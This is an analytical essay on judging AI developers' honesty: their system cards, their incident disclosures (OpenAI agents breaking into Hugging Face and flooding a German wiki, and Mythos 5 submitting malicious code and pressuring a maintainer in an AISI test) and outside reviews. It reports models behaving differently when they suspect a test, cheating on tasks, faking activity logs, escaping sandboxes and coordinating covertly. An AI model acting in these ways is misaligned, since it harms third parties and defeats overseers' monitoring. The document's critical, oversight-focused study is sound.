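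The cards are less clear about what result would have stopped the release. For Mythos 5.2, teams of experts spent up to 16 hours using the model on a biology exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. None of their reports scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next danger threshold in biology, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have counted as reaching it. That complaint seems right. The results are detailed and some are unfavourable, but if the next model saves 25 working days, readers won't be able to tell whether Anthropic should have held it back.

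Anthropic corrects its system cards in public. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and two days later added a dated list of changes, including corrections to charts that had the wrong model name. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. An assessor should give credit for both revisions, because a company that never revises its reports is more likely to be hiding its mistakes than to be making none.

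### When a model suspects it is being tested

All these questions assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. So an honest company can run a sound test, report it in full and still misinform readers about how the model behaves in use.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through many simulated situations to measure how often the model privately treated a situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice. Investigators used tools that read some of the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had done both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%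 for Opus 5.

Outside testers face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes test awareness as an important limitation of its work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently and make the results less reliable. AISI also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release testing points to a wider decline in several properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model.

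Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's 43% how far to adjust the other results in the card. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), offers a clue. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single, rather artificial task and calls the results very tentative.

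Readers can use those numbers to estimate how much a safety result might shift. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it does not. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its developer would measure a cheating rate of about 10% and could report that figure in good faith. Customers whose work never looks like a test would see 34%. These figures are illustrative, and the gap for a real model could be much smaller.

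Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description pushed its results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. That may help explain peralice's finding, since the added line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. The most useful thing a developer could publish is the size and direction of the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use, which Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun tracking.

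Publishing figures on test awareness still counts as candour. The figures weaken the company's own argument that its model is safe, and outsiders could not have worked out Anthropic's 43%, because measuring it took access to the model's internals. The disclosure is incomplete while the effect on behaviour remains unreported, but an assessor who marked Anthropic down for the 43% and did not mark down a rival that published nothing would be rewarding the less candid company. The rival's models may well have the same problem. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American ones.

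### Models used inside the company before release

A system card usually appears when a model goes on sale, but the company's staff may have been using the model for months by then. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows that a version existed at least 47 days before the public could use it. During such a period, a model can write code for its successors, handle confidential data or break out of a test before the people it might harm can read its system card.

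Companies also often run these models with fewer protections. In testing they have a good reason to, because a filter that blocks hacking requests would hide how well a model can hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running without such safeguards as standard for hacking tests. But the test environment then has to be properly sealed, and it was not in the incidents Anthropic examined.

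Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan also said the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. Chan did not tie this to a particular case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

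An assessor should ask a developer whether its staff are using a model more capable than any on sale, when they started, what tests it passed first, and which safeguards are off and for whom. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some of this. It has sections on unreleased models and on the review a model goes through before staff can use it, and it assesses a system identified only as "Model 2". This goes further than a system card, which doesn't cover models the company never releases. But the report comes out only every few months, so staff could start using a new model, and it could do months of internal work and cause trouble, before the next edition.

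Readers also need to know how widely a company searched for problems before it reported how many it found. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. It then discovered a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence that no other cases exist than the first scan was, and readers can judge this only because Anthropic published both totals.

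### Reporting standards and results without safeguards

If every company followed the same reporting standard, assessors could compare cards line by line. The most developed standard for dangerous abilities is McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria are meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge whether a test was any good. They fall into six categories: how the test relates to a real threat, how its designers built and scored it, how hard testers tried to draw out the ability, how the model performed, how people or other models performed for comparison, and how the company interpreted the results. The standard also includes examples of good reporting.

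Some developers already share such details privately with government institutes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts find flaws and suggest better methods. It compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Those reports came out before the standard existed, so their omissions did not break a commitment to follow it. A developer that has since promised to follow STREAM would break that promise if its later reports left out what the standard requires.

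A standard like STREAM can show that a report is complete, but not that the numbers are true or that the company picked a demanding test. Its first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so even a perfect score gives no information about hacking, deception or internal use.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. Two models might each give useful answers to 2% of dangerous questions with their safeguards on, but with the safeguards off, one might answer 4% and the other 80%. If their model cards gave only the 2% figure, they would look equally safe. But anyone who stole the second model or got around its safeguards would have a dangerous tool, so its developer needs much better security and a faster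 response when someone defeats a safeguard. Publishing only the 80% figure would wrongly suggest that ordinary users can get those answers.

Bowen and colleagues examined the leading companies' disclosures in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, did not use standard methods, and often described the results too vaguely to inform policy. One objection to publishing both sets of results is that thieves could use a high score without safeguards to identify which model is worth stealing. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring companies to give the full results to approved government bodies, while setting a lower minimum for what they must tell the public. A company worried about theft could publish a broad range, such as "over half", which would still let a buyer see how much depends on the safeguards.

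## Judging candour about incidents

A company can prepare a system card for months, but after an incident it must decide quickly what to tell people who may be angry with it. The company also usually knows far more than anyone else about what happened. How it behaves then is some of the best evidence of its candour, as long as an assessor measures the same things every time.

### What to measure

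An assessor needs five dates: when the company got its first warning, when it recognised that something serious had happened, when it told the victim, when it told the public, and when it published a full account.

A long gap between the first warning and the company's recognition of an incident suggests that the company monitors its models poorly, or that the staff who saw the warning could not get anyone to act on it. This is mainly a failure of competence. Waiting a long time to tell the victim after recognising the incident is a failure of candour, because the company knows about the danger and the victim cannot protect itself. A company that discovers a break-in after a year and announces it the next day has been candid, but its victim has still been exposed for a year. If assessors counted only from recognition, they would not penalise companies for failing to look for incidents.

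A company can reasonably delay publishing the details of a flaw until someone has fixed it, because publishing them sooner would help other attackers. But it can nearly always tell the victim at once, and it can tell the public that something happened while holding back the technical details.

A company can also disclose an incident quickly but incompletely, so the assessor should ask whether it volunteered the news or someone else exposed it. Reporting something that outsiders were unlikely to discover is much stronger evidence of candour than confirming what a journalist is about to print.

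Completeness is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what is missing. One solution is to collect the questions that victims, researchers and journalists ask before the full account comes out, then check how many the account answers.

Early statements about an incident are often wrong, and a company deserves credit for correcting them. The assessor should look at whether the company found and announced the errors itself, and whether all the errors had made it look better.

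The account should also cover managers' decisions. A model breaks out of a test partly because people decided which safeguards to switch off, who would watch the test and whether to carry on after an alarm. The company had more control over those decisions than over any other part of the incident, which gives it a strong motive to leave them out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's own technical report, published on August 26. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the report's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed the agents' behaviour during one week of July.

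OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 another alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

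The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what its agents had been doing on its own network.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI linked its own models to the attack. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

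| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the June alert to detection | June 27 to July 19 | 22 |
| From the first compromise to telling Hugging Face | July 11 to July 20 | 9 |
| From detection to telling Hugging Face | July 19 to July 20 | 1 |
| From detection to telling the public | July 19 to July 21 | 2 |
| From the first public statement to the full report | July 21 to August 26 | 36 |

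The first interval depends on which warning the assessor starts from. It shrinks to 14 days counting from July 5 and grows to about 54 counting from what the internal team saw in late May. None of these warnings concerned the attack on Hugging Face, which had not happened yet. OpenAI therefore could not have told Hugging Face about it in June, but it could have stopped the test.

OpenAI therefore took a long time to notice the incident but disclosed it quickly. On a favourable reading, the delay is understandable because signs of hacking would have looked normal during a hacking test. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. It also reported that a day earlier OpenAI had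 described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In its August report, OpenAI also disclosed the decision to continue the test on June 27, which outsiders would probably never have discovered.

On the critical reading, OpenAI had good reason to stop well before July 11. It found on July 5 that agents had seized control of an internal service, and restarted the tests two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI also had little choice about going public. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI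 server, so they might have traced the attack to OpenAI without its help.

Both readings are largely right, because they concern different things. OpenAI's monitoring and internal communication failed badly, but there is no sign that it hid its role from Hugging Face once it understood that role. The quick announcement is only moderate evidence of candour, because exposure was likely anyway.

### How complete OpenAI's account was

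OpenAI's first statement (2026) gave only an outline and mentioned none of the warnings from May, June or early July. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on July 27, 11 days after announcing the attack, and OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report came 30 days after Hugging Face's.

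OpenAI did use those bullet points to correct itself. It had called one of the models involved a "pre-release model", but now explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack.

In the same update, OpenAI assured readers that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed in the technical report that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had broken into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The two statements are consistent because they concern different break-ins, and OpenAI stressed that this model had received different training from Astra. But a customer who took the July reassurance as good news about Astra would also have wanted to know about the break-in at OpenAI.

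Readers can judge OpenAI's August report by whether it gave the details outsiders had wanted. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by July 24 the security company Penligent had listed eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, including which models were involved, what task they had and what they accessed. The August report discloses most of them. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts but published only extracts.

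Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the technical report left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and examples of the agents' messages. The missing messages matter little, because OpenAI quoted several in a shorter summary the same day. But readers need the instructions to judge how far the agents departed from them.

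The report is weakest on management decisions. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also disclosed that it could already monitor models' written reasoning, but had mainly done so for its staff's coding work rather than for research tests. It estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Where to use the existing monitoring was a choice about priorities, and that choice seems to have mattered as much as any software flaw.

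But the report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on June 27, whether anyone senior reviewed their advice, or who approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its procedures. Naming junior employees who made a bad call mid-shift would be unfair, but the company could say how much authority they had to stop a test and what the consequences of stopping it would have been.

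### July's assurances and September's disclosures

In its July 28 update, OpenAI also wrote that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the attack on Hugging Face. On September 4 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for programmers and used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks.

OpenAI had not announced that its agents were posting on a German wiki. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, reported that two outside researchers discovered the posts in late August by searching the open web for signs of misbehaving agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) put the total at roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents started posting on May 24, and in June a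 moderator noticed and began deleting their pages.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone. That denial is narrower than the accusation, which was about executives.

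An assessor deciding whether the wiki makes the July assurance false has to check whether the two concern the same events, and they don't. The wiki activity overlapped with the early stages of the Hugging Face incident, and in both cases agents left messages for one another, but the agents were on different sites and doing different tasks. OpenAI's August report doesn't mention the wiki. The wiki activity was also less severe, since filling a public website with unwanted posts does much less damage than taking over a company's servers.

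Scale is more debatable. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board behind the Hugging Face attack. The wiki had far fewer messages, but they appeared under more than 3,700 names. One agent could have used several names, so the higher number of names does not show that more agents took part.

The assurance was therefore probably true as worded, but it was much less reassuring than it sounded because it was compatible with any number of smaller incidents. OpenAI had mentioned some of these in the same update, including its agents' access to a few accounts during other tests, but it had not mentioned the wiki.

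Whether that omission was dishonest depends on when OpenAI found out, which it has not said. Visitors using OpenAI's own network browsed the wiki on June 21, according to SiliconANGLE, and the agents' editing stopped the next day, though Willison lists one last burst of edits on July 1 and 2. If the visitors were employees who understood what they were looking at, people at OpenAI knew about the incident for 76 days before the company acknowledged it on September 5. But the visits alone don't show who the visitors were, or whether they told anyone in charge.

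Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, makes the more serious charge. After the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If so, OpenAI was asked directly and chose neither to disclose the wiki incident nor to say that it knew of nothing comparable. It did report the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

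OpenAI says in its defence that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, as a research topic to cover in system cards. It handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach, for which companies have established procedures. This plausibly explains why nobody at OpenAI automatically announced the wiki incident, but thousands of edits to someone else's website are hard to regard as purely a research topic. Stan objects that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld actual instances. For example, it told readers that Astra sometimes tried to evade oversight, but not what its agents had done to the wiki.

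Later in September, Mills reported that OpenAI's agents had also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. Sam Altman maintained that the attack on Hugging Face was the worst case the company had seen, and admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". These too were separate events, so they don't by themselves contradict what OpenAI wrote in July. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing the date it discovered each incident.

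### OpenAI's new reporting procedure

The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment incidents (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On September 16, it announced a procedure and published six incident reports, the first under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

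*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's reports. In one case, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked credentials and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. Models also uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January. Another report describes agents using an internal service as a message board during training, which seems to overlap with what OpenAI had already disclosed in August.

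The oldest case took about 11 months to reach the public, a long time for anyone whose material a model had put online. But the disclosures were voluntary and included embarrassing details that outsiders would have struggled to find. They are better evidence of candour than OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident, though the company was under heavy pressure to show it had changed.

Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue a notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees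 who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership.

The two targets are an improvement because outsiders can check a number of days. They would be more useful if the clock started when an employee flagged a case. If it starts when the reviewers choose a track, a case could wait for months without missing its target.

The slowest track is a bigger problem because it has no fixed deadline. Hugging Face and the German wiki were both outside parties, so the incidents that led OpenAI to write the procedure could easily have ended up on that track. A victim may need time to repair its systems and may not want publicity, but OpenAI could allow for this by setting a deadline for telling the victim and a later one for telling the public.

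OpenAI's own teams also decide whether something counts as an incident and which track it belongs on, and an employee who objects can appeal only to more senior people at the company. That is awkward because staff had accused executives of telling them to keep quiet about the wiki. An outside organisation could check a sample of the cases OpenAI decided not to publish. Failing that, the company could regularly publish how many cases employees had flagged, how many it had disclosed and how long the rest had been waiting.

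OpenAI was more open about management's responsibility this time. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that there were "also things internally that we can change and improve". OpenAI acknowledged that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch these incidents.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's first search of test transcripts missed a break-in, and the company later corrected its count. The correction is good evidence of candour, because outsiders could not easily have discovered the error. Mills also reported that Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

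A case involving AISI, the UK government's testing institute, is harder to score. In a test the institute ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic each published an assessment in October, about three months later. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that no harm had resulted. It also reported the unflattering result that, when the scenario was replayed, Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

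Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is blunter than companies usually are about their own products. It disclosed that the test had run with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, so readers can see that people's choices about the test contributed to what happened. Two accounts from different organisations also make omissions easier to spot. But a government body had run the test, so Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident quiet, and its frankness here is weaker evidence than its correction of the break-in count.

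The best-known comparable case at Meta is older and concerns the company's rules for its chatbots rather than an escaped agent. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them errors inconsistent with its policies. But Reuters reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and that Meta declined to provide the revised version.

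Meta does badly on most of the measures in this case. It acted in response to exposure, and outsiders could not check the correction. Calling the passages errors didn't explain how they had got through the approval process. But the case is only limited evidence of how Meta would report an incident involving its agents today, because it is more than a year old and a leaked policy gives a company less to investigate than a break-in does.

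| Incident | How the public found out | Timing | Completeness | Management decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI admitted responsibility | Two days after detection, with a full report 36 days later | Detailed, with some corrections, but without the agents' instructions | Some disclosed, few explained |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters exposed it | Weeks after staff knew, by their own account | OpenAI did not say when it found out | Blamed on treating misalignment as a research topic |
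| Anthropic: AISI test | The institute and Anthropic published assessments | Assessments about three months after the test | Two accounts that readers can compare | Test settings disclosed |
| Meta: chatbot rules | Reuters obtained the document | Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked | Revised rules not provided | Described as errors, despite staff approval |

The incidents in the table vary too much in severity to support a ranking of the companies, and OpenAI's two rows differ from each other almost as much as from the other companies' rows. OpenAI spoke promptly when the victim was a well-known company that had already disclosed the incident, but said nothing when it was a wiki that hardly anyone used. The difference in severity may explain some of that. But people affected by a minor incident have less power to make a company talk, so an assessor should give particular weight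 to how the company treats them.

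## Using outside investigators and employees as checks

Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, whose models carried it out. Investigators whom a developer lets in, and its own employees, can also see inside the company and reveal things it would rather leave out. But both groups depend on the company, and an assessor has to allow for that.

### What an outside check adds

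METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what readers gain from a second opinion. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of that report and a lot of unpublished data, so its agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from someone who had read only the public text.

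How far readers can trust an outside assessment depends on its terms. A company that picks its own assessor can pick a lenient one, and an assessor that hopes for more work or another invitation has a reason to be lenient. If the company must agree to the questions, the assessor can answer all of them correctly without addressing the most important one. Readers also need to know whether the assessor could question staff and choose which records to examine, whether it had time to read the material, and whether the company could edit the result.

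### The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack

On July 29, 2026, eight days after admitting that its models were responsible, OpenAI agreed to let three investigators in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited them back twice, so they spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) openly describes the terms of the investigation, and its critics draw much of their evidence from it.

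OpenAI set the period for the investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had seven agreed questions for that period, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI requested one of the seven, on whether the hacking benchmark had itself contributed. The question was reasonable, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI.

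The review's scope excluded company processes, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The review therefore could not supply what OpenAI's account left out about its managers' decisions.

The investigators got better access to data, but only because they pushed for it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the agents' main message board, for a total of about 1,300 without duplicates. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's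 activity, so readers don't have to take OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

To read the transcripts themselves, the three investigators would each have had to get through about 72 a day for six days, and many ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered roughly 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's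 summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run Sol. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators therefore paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

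METR needs good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting in outside investigators. They disclosed in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process".

### Whether the review was independent

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and call the three investigators some of the most respected in their field. But they object that OpenAI, which had a great deal of money and reputation at stake, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI can also decide whether to invite them again, which gives it influence over a report even if it redacts nothing.

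METR replies that it stands by its substantive claims despite these trade-offs. It says OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data, and that the review sets a strong precedent for investigating future incidents. Later events give the precedent argument some support. In October OpenAI let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents, and they found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. But METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before the incident, and by October both companies were under heavy public pressure. Another problem with the argument is that the same worry about discouraging the next company will apply to every report METR writes.

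The critics are right about who controlled the review, but its findings still have value. OpenAI had said that its agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts, which matters to anyone who relies on such records to catch a misbehaving model. An assessor can put considerable weight on the review's account of what agents did on the message board that week, but the review provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI's managers handled the incident.

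### The access METR asked for

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of a proper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it was able to interview staff and read most of the relevant transcripts, but it did not get access to the main model or the training data.

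After the review, Cotra wrote that the world should not have to rely on companies to volunteer data or bring in investigators. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive material.

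METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

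### How air-accident investigators work

When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. It decides what to examine and can compel companies to produce records and witnesses. It relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline because they know the aircraft best, but they work under its direction and do not write its conclusions. US law bars the use of the board's final reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

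| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB investigation of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of investigators | OpenAI decided whom to let in | The board appoints its own staff |
| Payment | METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits | Public money |
| Scope | Seven questions about an 18-day period | Anything the board thinks contributed, including management |
| Records and people | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | The board can compel both |
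| Time | Six days on site | Often a year or more |
| Control of the text | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board decides, after hearing comments |

The comparison has limits. A year is a long time to wait when developers release new models every few months, although an agency could publish basic facts early, as the NTSB does. Crash investigators can draw on decades of knowledge about why planes fail, while researchers are still working out why models misbehave. Critics also object to the NTSB's reliance on manufacturers, which have a stake in the outcome, and an AI agency would probably depend even more on developers' engineers. But these problems don't justify letting the company under investigation set the scope.

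### Proposals for regular audits

An investigation after an accident comes too late to prevent it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes regular audits of frontier developers instead. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser and lead author of the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, wants auditors to examine each company as well as its models. They would use secure access to confidential information to verify the company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

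The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and co-authors recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the methods for the top levels are not ready. A buyer who learned that a company had passed an audit could then ask which level the audit reached. The METR and Redwood review would probably rank low on this scale, however good the investigators were.

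Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is moving faster than the science it depends on. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who wrote in a personal capacity, still considers auditing a valuable role but fears that standards will come to depend on private judgements that other researchers cannot examine.

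Cotra's objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against one that checks what a company did. With existing methods, an auditor could find out whether at least 200 Anthropic employees received the full August Risk Report, or how much computing power OpenAI gave its former safety team. Auditors could start with promises like these, which outsiders currently can't check, and wait to judge overall risk until the methods improve.

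### The dispute over assessors' ties

Few people know enough to investigate a frontier developer, and many of them have worked at one or have friends there. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of models and take money from funders focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Sceptics in the industry say METR has so many financial and personal ties to Anthropic that Anthropic's competitors would never accept it as an evaluator.

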